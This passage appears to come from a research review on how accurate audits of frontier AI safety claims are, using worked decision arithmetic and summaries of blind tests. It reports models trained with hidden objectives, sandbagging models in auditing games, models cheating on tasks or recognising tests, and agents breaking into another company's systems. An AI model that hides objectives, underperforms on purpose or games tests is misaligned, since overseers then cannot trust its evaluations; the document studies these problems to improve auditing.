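A commissioner may also treat a pass as grounds for a release that the evidence doesn't support. At *p* = 20%, the right choice without an audit is to hold. A pass from the weak auditor lowers the chance that the claim is false only to 15.2%, still above the 9.1% threshold. A commissioner who releases on every such pass loses an average of 44 per audit compared with holding, and the loss doubles if use doubles.

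The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that make fewer mistakes than people. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on AI output in fields such as patent examination and court filings, warns that the number of failures rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes how official guidance could produce false reassurance. The UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit of September 2026 lists independent testing among the ways to treat a risk in a public-sector project. A team that records such testing can lower the project's remaining risk score. But the toolkit doesn't specify how independent the testers must be, and they might use an AI model from the same family as the one they are testing. This example doesn't show how often such scores mislead or how people respond to them.

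One remedy is to publish both of the auditor's error rates alongside the pass. A commissioner could also limit how fast use grows after a pass, but setting the right limit requires an accurate estimate of the detection rate. An auditor believed to catch 80% of false claims would seem to justify letting use grow to five times its original level. If the true figure is 60%, expected harm exceeds what it would have been without the audit once use passes 2.5 times that level.

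### The burden on honest developers

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) works out how much auditing is too much when auditors sometimes accuse honest people. Strategic classification is the study of how to select among applicants who can alter what the selector sees. In the paper's model, a firm such as a lender chooses how often to audit applicants and how severely to punish those it flags. Unqualified applicants can fake their qualifications at a cost. Audits sometimes also flag qualified applicants, who have no need to fake anything.

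As the firm audits more, its decisions go through three stages:

1. At low rates, unqualified applicants still fake, and the firm catches some of them.
2. At the rate that just deters faking, they all stop, and accuracy jumps. Further audits can then only harm honest applicants.
3. At a much higher rate, qualified applicants stop applying too, and accuracy collapses.

Welfare is highest at the start of the second stage if deterring the fakers does more good than the false alarms do harm at that rate. Otherwise, it is better not to audit.

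The running example has the same three stages. With *G* = 100 and *W* = 300, the lowest audit rate that meets the deterrence condition is 31% for the accurate auditor and 50% for the weak one. At those rates, an honest developer earns an average of 87.5 from the release with the accurate auditor and 40 with the weak one. In general, an honest developer audited at the lowest sufficient rate loses a fraction *f*/*s* of its gain, whatever its assets. If the weak auditor checked more than 83% of claims, honest developers would expect to lose money by making a true claim and would stop applying.

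This limits how much safety work audits can encourage. A developer that must spend money to make its claim true will do so only if something remains after the false alarms. The most it will spend is

*G*·(*s* − *f*) / *s*

Audits can get a developer to do safety work that costs up to 87.5 with the accurate auditor, but only up to 40 with the weak one. If the work costs 60, no audit rate gets a developer to do it under the weak auditor. The developer lies when audits are rare and withdraws once they are frequent enough to stop it lying. The most important precautions may be expensive, so a weak auditor could exclude developers that would have become safe under a better one.

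In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, as in Becker's, rare audits with heavy penalties can deter as effectively as frequent audits with light ones, and they cost less. A firm that ignores the suffering of the falsely accused therefore chooses the heaviest penalty it can and audits as little as possible.

A planner who counts the harm to people falsely accused audits more and punishes less than the firm would. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that this harm grows faster than the penalty, for instance with the penalty's square. The best penalty then depends on how error-prone and expensive audits are and how much weight false accusations carry, but not on how tempting it is to cheat. If cheating becomes more tempting, the planner increases detection and leaves the penalty unchanged. With the values from one of their simulations, where acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, their formula sets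 the planner's loss from being caught at about 4.8, and the planner detects 18% of the most tempted fakers. The firm would raise the loss to the maximum of 8 and detect 11%.

In the running example, an accurate auditor with *W* = 300 wrongly flags 3.1% of honest claims, and each false alarm costs the developer 400. With *W* = 1,000, it wrongly flags 1.1%, and each false alarm costs 1,100. The average loss per honest claim is 12.5 in both cases. Because *W* is everything the courts can take, each of these false alarms could close a company, and a commissioner that never has to compensate that company has little reason to take this harm into account.

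A firm that ignores false accusations may audit too little when it can change the penalty, but too much when the penalty is fixed. In a simulation of 12,000 applicants with a fixed penalty, the firm's own results were best when it audited at 80% of the maximum intensity, while welfare was highest at 75%.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model has no appeals, and it assumes that each applicant applies only once and knows the audit policy in advance. An appeal that clears innocent developers cheaply would lower *f* and reduce the whole burden. But a frontier developer applies again with every new AI model, and a wrongful flag could damage its reputation each time.

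### Better scores without better safety

A developer that expects a test can improve its system or only its score. In an example from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, the choice depends on how likely cheating is to be detected. An applicant who falls short of a lender's standard can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, plus a further 2 if caught. If the lender detects 5% of misreports, misreporting costs 0.3 on average and the applicant cheats. If it detects 40%, misreporting costs 1.0 on average and the applicant earns the credential. So a measure that is easy to fake can still be useful if someone checks the evidence behind it.

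The commissioner's main risk is relying on a detection rate from before developers learned to prepare for the test. Suppose preparation cuts the accurate auditor's detection rate from 80% to 40%. At *p* = 20%, the commissioner releases a system that passes, believing that the chance of a false claim is 5.3% when it is actually 14.3%. The audit seemed to be worth 32 before its fee, but it now loses 48 compared with holding the system back.

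Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, examine whether a published score can still certify safety when the audited company tries to game it. Their case is platforms that recommend content to children. A regulator scores each item for harmfulness and approves the platform if the average is low enough. But the platform can show the same harmful message with a different caption, thumbnail or wording that happens to score lower. The average then falls even though children see just as much harmful material.

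Burnat and Davidson's repair is to group items that mean the same thing, publish the groups, and give every item the highest score in its group. The platform then gains nothing by swapping one item for another in the same group. They prove that this is the most lenient repair that gives all items in a group the same score and never lowers an item's original score.

In the worked example, the platform passes if its average score is 0.20 or less. Every harmful group contains at least one version that scores 0.85 or more. After the repair, a pass guarantees that at most 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%, of what the platform shows is harmful. Before the repair, one harmful version scored only 0.10, so the equivalent limit was 0.20/0.10, or 200%, and a platform could pass while showing only that version.

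The guarantee weakens if the groups contain mistakes. Burnat and Davidson add an allowance for error, which has to cover the worst items rather than just the average error rate, because a platform could concentrate on the few items that the auditor has misjudged. Long chains of near-equivalents are also a hazard, since each step may look harmless while the two ends mean different things. The repair also does not cover new kinds of variation missing from the published groups.

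Burnat and Davidson tested their method on synthetic data from recommendation systems, so it is only a suggestion for frontier AI. An auditor might ask a model for the same dangerous instructions in five ways. If the model refuses four times and complies once, its failure rate is 20% on average and 100% in the worst case. The worst case is more relevant to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep rephrasing the request. But using the worst case would also flag more developers whose safeguards fail only on a phrasing nobody would try.

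A company can also pass an audit without being safe by changing its system afterwards. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how far a company can depart from what the auditor certified if it only has to keep the decisions the auditor saw. Suppose a lender approves 60% of 500 men and 40% of 500 women, and an auditor can record 100 decisions. Even if the auditor chooses those 100 as well as possible, the lender can later widen the gap in approval rates from 20 percentage points to 80. The auditor would need to record 400 of the 1,000 decisions to prevent any widening.

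That is a worst case, in which the company can build a system that makes any pattern of decisions. In experiments with standard types of model, Verma and colleagues found less room for manipulation, and larger audits reduced it but didn't eliminate it. The result concerns fairness, but the same difficulty arises whenever an auditor tests a small part of what a system can do and the developer then releases something else. Repeated checks of the released system would help. Secure hardware can also prove which code is running, but *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cautions that this doesn't prove the code behaves well.

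### When a weak standard lowers safety

A standard can reduce safety even if everyone meets it honestly. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The creator invests in safety first, and the specialist adds to it. They share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety, and each company's costs grow with the square of its own contribution to safety.

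In the main example, final safety is 0.5 without regulation. If the creator and the specialist split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. If a regulator then requires the specialist, but not the creator, to deliver safety of at least 0.49, the creator can stop contributing, because the specialist will still find it just worthwhile to meet the minimum alone. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the creator's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, and the specialist's profit falls from 0.19 to almost nothing.

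The drop in this example is small, but Laufer and colleagues prove that, for costs of this form, some minimum on the specialist alone will reduce safety however the two companies divide the revenue, unless one of them takes everything. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't have this effect. Minimums for both companies can make everyone better off. If the creator must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, because each can now rely on the other to do its share.

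The model has no auditor and assumes that both companies obey the rules, so it shows the danger of a weak standard that applies to only one company but gives no direct evidence about inaccurate auditors. Its lessons still seem to apply to audits. A pass mark below what developers already achieve may give them a reason to do less, and auditing only the finished product may let the company that supplied the underlying AI model leave safety to its customers.

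### More flags than anyone can review

Flags are useful only if somebody has time to investigate them. Suppose auditors check 100 claims, of which 5 are false, and expert reviewers can investigate only 10 flags, which they choose at random. A review always shows whether the claim is true, and the commissioner ignores unreviewed flags.

| Auditor | Detection rate, false-alarm rate | Flags | False claims that reviewers confirm |
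|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80%, 10% | 13.5 | 3.0 of 5 |
| Weak | 50%, 30% | 31 | 0.8 of 5 |
| Weak, with fewer false alarms | 50%, 10% | 12 | 2.1 of 5 |
| More sensitive but less selective | 90%, 60% | 61.5 | 0.7 of 5 |

The last auditor flags more false claims than any other, yet its flags lead to the fewest confirmed cases. Once reviewers are fully occupied, the number of confirmed cases depends only on the share of flags that are correct, so halving the false-alarm rate helps as much as doubling the detection rate. In practice, the weak auditor catches 16% of false claims instead of 50%, which is below the 25% needed to deter a developer with *W* = 300. Auditing about a third of the claims would keep the reviewers just as busy and confirm just as many false claims, for a third of the fees.

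Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model firms that adapt to enforcement and reach a similar conclusion about false alarms. A regulator chooses how well to detect harmful conduct. After the regulator catches and punishes a firm, the firm can stop or pay to redesign the conduct so that the regulator must detect it again. Because penalties are limited, there are three possible outcomes: the firm complies throughout, does harm until the regulator catches it, or keeps redesigning indefinitely.

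Better monitoring can lead a firm to stop once caught instead of redesigning endlessly, but only if the regulator invests enough. If it invests less, it may catch more violations and add to its own workload while total harm stays the same. Jin and colleagues find that the necessary investment rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper. When human reviewers are scarce, the false-alarm rate of the AI that selects cases matters as much as how intensively the regulator monitors.

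A developer could block only the exact attack that an auditor reported and release a model with the same underlying weakness. The next audit would find a variation of that attack, and the pattern would repeat. An auditor who asks the developer to fix the weakness itself and checks for related attacks makes this strategy harder.

Overload also changes how people review. In *Queue & AI* (2026), time spent checking one AI output delays everything behind it in the queue. As the queue grows, reviewers should therefore check only outputs with a higher risk of error. They should check more when a missed error would do serious harm and when review is good at finding errors. Both conditions fit frontier safety well, but reviewers there should still check less as the queue grows.

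Hiring more reviewers may not prevent a backlog. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that hiring increases capacity linearly at best, while the workload can compound. That argument assumes anyone can submit work, but only about a dozen companies make frontier safety claims. A backlog therefore seems more likely within a single audit than across audits, for example when software flags thousands of entries in a developer's logs for a few specialists to read.

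At a prior of 5%, an unreviewed flag from the accurate auditor justifies holding a system back until someone can review it, but one from the weak auditor does not. Holding back all 21 of the weak auditor's unreviewed cases would prevent about 1,690 in expected harm but lose about 1,930 in benefits.

### Does a second auditor help?

If two auditors make independent mistakes, the chance that both miss a false claim is (1 − *s*)². If they make exactly the same mistakes, it is still 1 − *s*. Between these extremes, with a correlation of *ρ* between their misses, the chance is

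(1 − *s*)² + *ρ*·*s*·(1 − *s*)

| Chance that both auditors miss a false claim | Two accurate auditors | Two weak auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (*ρ* = 0) | 4% | 25% |
| Partly shared errors (*ρ* = 0.44) | 11% | 36% |
| Fully shared errors (*ρ* = 1) | 20% | 50% |

The middle figure comes from *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, which draws on a study of AI models acting as judges. Nine judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring AI-generated answers, so the figure may not apply to audits. Separate teams of people can share blind spots too. The paper cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

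Adding more auditors may not solve this. If a tool causes every auditor who uses it to miss a certain fault, adding more auditors who use that tool won't help. If auditors each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.44, shared blind spots like this could leave as many as 4.6% of faults undetected, however many auditors there are. But the same correlation could arise because some faults are harder to find than others, in which case nine auditors together would miss only about 0.9%. Data on pairs of auditors can't distinguish these explanations, so finding out which is right would require testing groups of at least three.

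The paper therefore grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales and uses the lowest grade as the overall grade. The first scale covers who controls the auditor, including who pays. The second covers the technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, such as the underlying model. The third covers who could have altered the evidence.

In the paper's calculations, an outside firm that audits an AI agent using the agent's own model family has an 8.9% chance of finding and reporting the kinds of fault it is worst at catching. An internal team that uses different technology and tamper-proof records has a 51.6% chance. These figures follow from assumed error and reporting rates, and nobody has measured them on real audits. Under a less favourable assumption about the different technology, the internal team's chance falls to 30.6%, which is still higher than the outside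 firm's. This suggests that a second auditor with the same tools may add little even if it has no connection to the first.

A second auditor also brings more false alarms if the commissioner holds a system back when either auditor flags it. Two accurate auditors with independent errors would together catch 96% of false claims but flag 19% of true ones. At *p* = 5%, this slightly reduces the value of auditing, from 30.5 to about 30, before subtracting the second fee. Holding the system back only when both flag the claim is better, but the second audit then adds 0.55, which is less than its cost of 5.

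At *p* = 20%, where the commissioner would hold without an audit, a second accurate auditor is much more useful. Requiring both auditors to clear the claim raises the value from 32 to 56.8 if their errors are independent. If their misses are correlated at 0.44, and their false alarms are too, the value is about 46, which still justifies the second fee. The commissioner can save part of that fee by ordering the second audit only if the first auditor clears the claim, and should choose a second auditor who will use different tests and evidence.

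## How accurate are audits of frontier AI today?

The detection and false-alarm rates in the running example are invented, and no published study seems to have measured either rate for a real audit of a frontier developer. Measuring them requires knowing which claims were false, and after most audits nobody finds out. Researchers have therefore used blind tests, in which one team plants a fault in an AI model and another examines the model without knowing what the fault is.

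### Blind tests with planted faults

In a 2025 study led by Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams to investigate. Three teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send the model messages failed (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

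Three out of four is a detection rate of 75%, but even if the teams had been equally well equipped, the 95% confidence interval with only four results would run from 19% to 99%. The study also included no healthy models built to provoke false alarms, so it can't be used to estimate *f*.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, measured both missed sandbaggers and false accusations. One team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team of similar size tried to identify those two. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and access to the models' weights, so they could study the internal workings as well as ask questions, but they could not retrain the models. They caught one of the sandbagging models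 but judged the other fit for release, and they wrongly accused all three models that did not sandbag.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They caught the sandbagging model they had missed before, but they became less confident about the other one and missed it. They still wrongly flagged two of the three non-sandbagging models. They gave both the sandbagging model they missed and the non-sandbagging model they cleared a 49% chance of sandbagging.

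AuditBench is the largest blind test so far. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Test | Auditors and models | Access | Faulty models found | Healthy models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
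| Hidden objective, 2025 | 4 human teams, 1 faulty model | Interface only for one team, more for the others | 3 of 4 attempts | No figure |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 human team, 2 faulty and 3 healthy models | Weights, without retraining | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Same team and models | Weights, with retraining | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 1 AI agent, 56 faulty models | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% of attempts | No figure |
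| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Same agent and models | A tool that writes many varied prompts | 58.0% of attempts | No figure |

Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of auditors and ten models (counting five from an easier practice round) can't yield reliable rates. They are plainly right about detection, since one catch out of two is consistent with almost any value of *s*. The false alarms are more informative. The team flagged all three healthy models, which an auditor with a 10% false-alarm rate would do only once in a thousand such tests, so on these models the team was not as accurate as the accurate auditor in the running example.

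Real audits should raise fewer false alarms than that, because the opposing team tried to make its healthy models look suspicious, which a developer is unlikely to do. Faults may also be easier to detect in practice. The opposing team trained the fault in directly, as a malicious developer might, and Taylor and colleagues think an accidental fault could be easier to find.

The most useful finding was that retraining on a single correct answer to the task restored full performance in both faulty models. Retraining sometimes raised the scores of healthy models too, so it is an unreliable way to identify sandbagging. But an auditor who only wants to know how capable a model is doesn't need to identify sandbagging, and can retrain the model first and report the higher score.

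The AuditBench percentages look more like detection rates, but they are not exactly that, because the agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour and could submit ten guesses, only one of which had to be right. An auditor who named ten suspicions about every model would raise false alarms about all the models that had no hidden behaviour. However, Haiku is a small model, and a more capable agent would probably find more of the planted behaviours.

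If we take the percentages as values of *s* anyway, the formulas give the highest false-alarm rate at which each audit would repay its cost of 5. At *p* = 5%, an audit with a detection rate of 58% repays its cost if it flags fewer than about 25% of true claims. With a detection rate of 35.5%, the limit is about 13%. In the group of models that was hardest to audit, average success across all the tools was 22.2%, which lowers the limit to only 6%. A detection rate of 22.2% is also below the 25% needed to deter a developer with *W* = 300.

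Detection rates vary even more between faults than between tools. Using conversation alone, the agent spotted excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. An auditor's overall detection rate therefore depends on the mix of faults tested, and nobody knows the mix in frontier models.

Auditors do better when the fault is in something they can read. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated audit of BIXBench, a published set of test tasks in which experts had already found 24 defects. The audit matched 17 to 20 of them exactly, depending on which AI model judged the match. This is a detection rate of 71% to 83%, close to the accurate auditor's. Counting partial matches, the audit found at least 23. The false-alarm rate is again unknown, because a finding that matched no known defect could be a mistake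 or a defect the experts had overlooked.

### Access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues studied what auditors need by training small neural networks, called probes, to do three auditing jobs. They varied each probe's size, the number of examples it had, and how deep its access to the audited model went. A model computes its answer in successive layers, and "access" here means receiving the numbers from those layers as well as the answer.

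For two of the jobs they report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case looks more suspicious to the auditor than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. AUROC is neither *s* nor *f*, because it describes the auditor's suspicions before anyone has decided how much suspicion justifies a flag. But it limits both. As long as a higher score always means stronger grounds for suspicion, accuracy at any cut-off satisfies

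*s* − *f* ≤ 2 × AUROC − 1

The accurate auditor, with an accuracy of 0.7, needs an AUROC of at least 0.85. The weak one needs 0.6.

| Auditing job | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts it by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Cuts it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting that a developer has misreported a model's response | Raises AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
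| Detecting lies by a language model | First layer adds 0.13 to AUROC, later ones 0.01 or less each | Adds 0.17 without a view of the layers, 0.06 with one | Adds at most 0.035 with plenty of data |

The pattern makes sense because unequal treatment is a property of a model's answers, so an auditor who collects enough answers can measure it from outside. A lie may look just like an honest answer, so access to the model's internals helps to detect it. More data can partly make up for less access. In lie detection, 3,000 transcripts without any layers gave an AUROC of 0.90, 100 transcripts with one layer gave 0.92, and 3,000 transcripts with one layer gave 0.98. A developer that refuses deep access could therefore offer more data instead, although the amount needed to make up for less access differed between the four language models that Goyal and colleagues tested.

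All of these lie-detection figures are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With the most data and full access, AUROC was 0.99 on familiar lies and averaged 0.67 on new kinds. That lowers the highest possible accuracy from 0.98 to 0.34, and the audit's maximum value in the running example from 89 to 31. On one kind of lie, two of the models' probes did no better than guessing. More data usually made results on new lies slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of their training examples. An auditor who checked this method only against familiar lies would, in good faith, report a detection rate far above the true one.

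The finding that computing power adds little also needs careful interpretation. Goyal and colleagues varied the size of the auditor's probe, not the budget for running the audited model, which can matter a great deal. In the AI Security Institute's cyberattack exercises, for instance, scores kept rising as the token budget grew.

AuditBench is further evidence that access does not guarantee accuracy. In one of the easier groups of models, tools that read a model's internals raised the auditing agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. In the hardest group, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use a good tool, or followed a misleading result and neglected questions that would have worked. The three best tools did not need access to the internals. Access helps auditors who have methods for using it, but those methods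 are still immature.

Real auditors usually have less access than the teams in these experiments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluations have not extended to developers' live internal systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure access that is technically possible and what companies have put in place. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, spending six days in OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. The researchers could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

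### How many tests does it take to find a rare fault?

Some faults appear in only a small fraction of a model's responses, and then accuracy depends on the number of tests. Suppose a fault appears with frequency *r*, and the auditor runs *n* independent tests. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − *r*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To see the fault at least once with probability *q*, the auditor needs

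1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≥ *q*

Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *r*)

When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing the fault needs about 3/*r* tests.

If a model gives dangerous instructions in one response out of 1,000, an auditor needs 2,995 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it happen, or 1,609 for the accurate auditor's 80% chance. If it happens once in 100,000 responses, a 95% chance takes about 300,000 tests. A fault that rare would still appear about ten times a day in a product that answers a million requests a day. Even after 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

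The grader, human or machine, also has to recognise dangerous responses when they appear. If it notices only half of them, the auditor needs 5,990 tests instead of 2,995. False alarms do more damage. If the grader wrongly marks one safe response in 1,000, then over 2,995 tests it will mark at least one response from 95% of models without the fault. An auditor who flags a claim whenever any response is marked would then have a detection rate near 100%, a false-alarm rate of 95% and almost no accuracy. This problem is easy to fix in this case, because a model without the fault gets only about three marks on average and a person can check them.

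*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends requiring organisations to show that their methods are valid before authorising them to verify AI systems. It cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose guidance calls for comparing computer models of reactor accidents with experiments. Testing AI auditors is hard because, by the same formula, an auditor would have to clear 29 healthy models in a row to show with 95% confidence that their false-alarm rate is below 10%, and Taylor and colleagues had six, including the practice round.

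### One model, several scores

More tests reduce random error, but auditors still have to decide how to score the results. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

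Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure lowers the estimate of a model's ability, and scoring it as a success raises it. Neither rule is clearly right, because a model that cheated might or might not have been able to complete the task honestly. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't complete tasks that take a skilled person a 40-hour week. An auditor would clear the claim if cheating counts as failure and flag it if cheating counts as success. Running more tasks would not resolve the disagreement, so the developer has to state the scoring rule before an auditor can check the claim.

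Automated audits are sensitive to choices that seem even smaller. In the tool Petri, one AI model invents a scenario to draw bad behaviour out of another, and other models grade the result from 1 to 10. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave the auditing model extra reading material and measured how the grades changed. They used four pairings of auditor and audited model, with about 20 runs for each.

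One of the behaviours was reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds on coding tasks that are impossible to complete properly. Other researchers have recommended letting the auditor browse a real software project to make such tests more realistic. When the auditor could do this, the average grade fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. When the auditor could read records of the audited model's behaviour on a related benchmark, the grade rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that rise also appeared when the auditor read only the benchmark's abstract.

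If a commissioner flagged any grade above 3, the same model could pass or fail depending on what its auditor had been given to read. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect for the two other behaviours they tested, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests, so the problem may affect only some kinds of fault. Auditors have to try several set-ups to find out which kinds, and an auditor who reports a result from only one set-up leaves out a large part of the uncertainty.

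### Models that recognise a test

The sample-size formula assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Many models can distinguish the two. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested 12 models on whether they could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model tested scored highest, and the companies have since released newer ones.

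This measures what models can do when asked, not whether they notice a test unprompted and act on it. There is some evidence that they do, though it is patchier. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. They also cite several experiments in which researchers suppressed a model's internal signs of recognising a test and its behaviour on safety tests changed.

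A model that recognises a test may behave better, which lowers *s*, or it may behave worse because it has noticed that nothing in a simulation has real consequences, which raises *f*. The formula can account for the first effect. If the model recognises a fraction *t* of the tests and shows its fault only in the others, the fault's frequency in testing falls from *r* to *r*·(1 − *t*). The example would then need about 30,000 tests instead of 2,995 if *t* were 90%, and no number of tests would be enough if *t* were 100%.

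An auditor can't simply measure a model's ability to recognize tests and correct for it, because there is more than one kind of recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measured. Li and colleagues had a similar difficulty. About 11% of the variation in their models' verdicts on real conversations depended on which AI model had taken part, although this should have made no difference.

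### Can behaviour prove that something is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and official guidance increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape human control, and that behavioural tests can't supply it. A test records only what a model does during the test, so a model that has a hidden objective but behaves well throughout leaves the same record as a model that has none. For such models *s* equals *f*, so accuracy is zero and, by Bayes' theorem, a clean record doesn't change *p*.

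The argument is narrower than its title suggests, because Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are good enough for bias, robustness within stated limits, and showing that a model has some capability. Their reading of the law is less secure than their reasoning about tests. They surveyed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents but checked only four against the original text, and they had to judge what kind of evidence each one assumes. A law that requires a company to assess a risk and publish its assessment doesn't necessarily require proof that the risk is absent.

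The best reply is that few faulty models may conceal themselves perfectly. Suppose a fraction *x* of them do, and the auditor flags those only as often as healthy models. If the auditor's detection rate for the rest is *s*₀, overall accuracy is

*s* − *f* = (1 − *x*)·(*s*₀ − *f*)

Concealment therefore reduces accuracy in proportion to how common it is. If half of all faulty models conceal their faults perfectly, the accurate auditor's detection rate drops from 80% to 45%. At *p* = 5%, the audit is still worth 13 before its fee, because a flag is still evidence of a fault.

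The reply fails at *p* = 20%, where the default is to hold the release. If half of the faulty models are undetectable, a clearance lowers the chance of a false claim only to 13%, which is still above the 9.1% threshold, so the audit is worth nothing. Behavioural tests can justify stopping a release that would otherwise go ahead, but they are a poor basis for allowing one that would otherwise be held. Nobody knows *x*, and behavioural tests can't reveal it. Seth and Sankarapu make a related point against the comparison with aircraft and medical devices. Engineers in those fields understand fairly well how their products fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which the products operate.

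Another option is to audit a different claim. A developer could design safeguards that limit the damage even if its model has a hidden objective, and auditors could test those safeguards. Seth and Sankarapu object that this provides evidence about the safeguards, while the law often requires evidence about the model. That seems a better reason to revise the law than to reject the approach, since whoever commissions an audit mostly cares about the harm.

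As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose using evidence from inside the model, which they would first test in voluntary pilots. This evidence includes a probe that must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%, by far the best pair of rates in this literature. But probes trained by Goyal and colleagues would have met the 0.95 threshold on familiar lies, and their AUROC averaged 0.67 on new ones. Seth and Sankarapu consider this kind of problem, where one weak form of assurance replaces another, the strongest objection to their proposal. If the pilots fail, they recommend that governments ask developers to substantiate less.

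### Which claims can auditors check accurately?

Auditors are most reliable when they can check a claim against existing records. For example, they can use dated logs and messages to check whether a company ran the tests it promised or whether the right person approved a release. METR found the missing answer in Anthropic's survey this way. Auditors can expect few false alarms on such claims, and few misses unless someone has forged or withheld records. This expectation is based on the nature of the work, since nobody seems to have run a blind test. A company could run one by removing a few approvals from a copy of its records and seeing whether the auditor notices.

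Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers whether management processes exist but not whether staff understand the work they approve. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified to the standard, and this omission matters more as AI writes more of their code. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent examiners pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. The method is untested, but it would turn a vague claim of human oversight into one that an auditor can check.

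Claims about models fall into a rough order:

| Claim | What would settle it | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain task | One genuine success | Shortcuts mistaken for success |
| A fault is rarer than a stated frequency | Enough realistic tests | Graders' mistakes; a model that recognises tests |
| The model cannot do a certain task | Nothing conclusive; repeated failure despite skilled effort and retraining is evidence | Too little effort or computing power |
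| The model has no hidden objective | No known method | Unknown rates of both errors |

Developers can move many claims up this order by rewording them. For example, an auditor can't yet confirm that a model has no hidden objective, but could confirm that four outside teams, each with the weights and the training data, searched for one for a stated number of hours and found nothing. How far that result should lower *p* depends on how often such teams find a planted objective, which more blind tests could measure.

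## When do developers, insurers and governments commission audits?

No law in the United States yet requires frontier developers to have their safety claims audited. The first such requirement, in Illinois, takes effect in January 2028. Until then, developers will pay for an audit only if they expect to gain from how customers, investors and insurers react to it.

### Why silence can look suspicious

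In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued, in separate papers, that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will do so, because buyers will think badly of any seller who stays silent. Suppose each developer knows the chance that its safety claim is false, and these chances are spread evenly from 0% to 20%. Buyers pay 1 less for every percentage point of risk.

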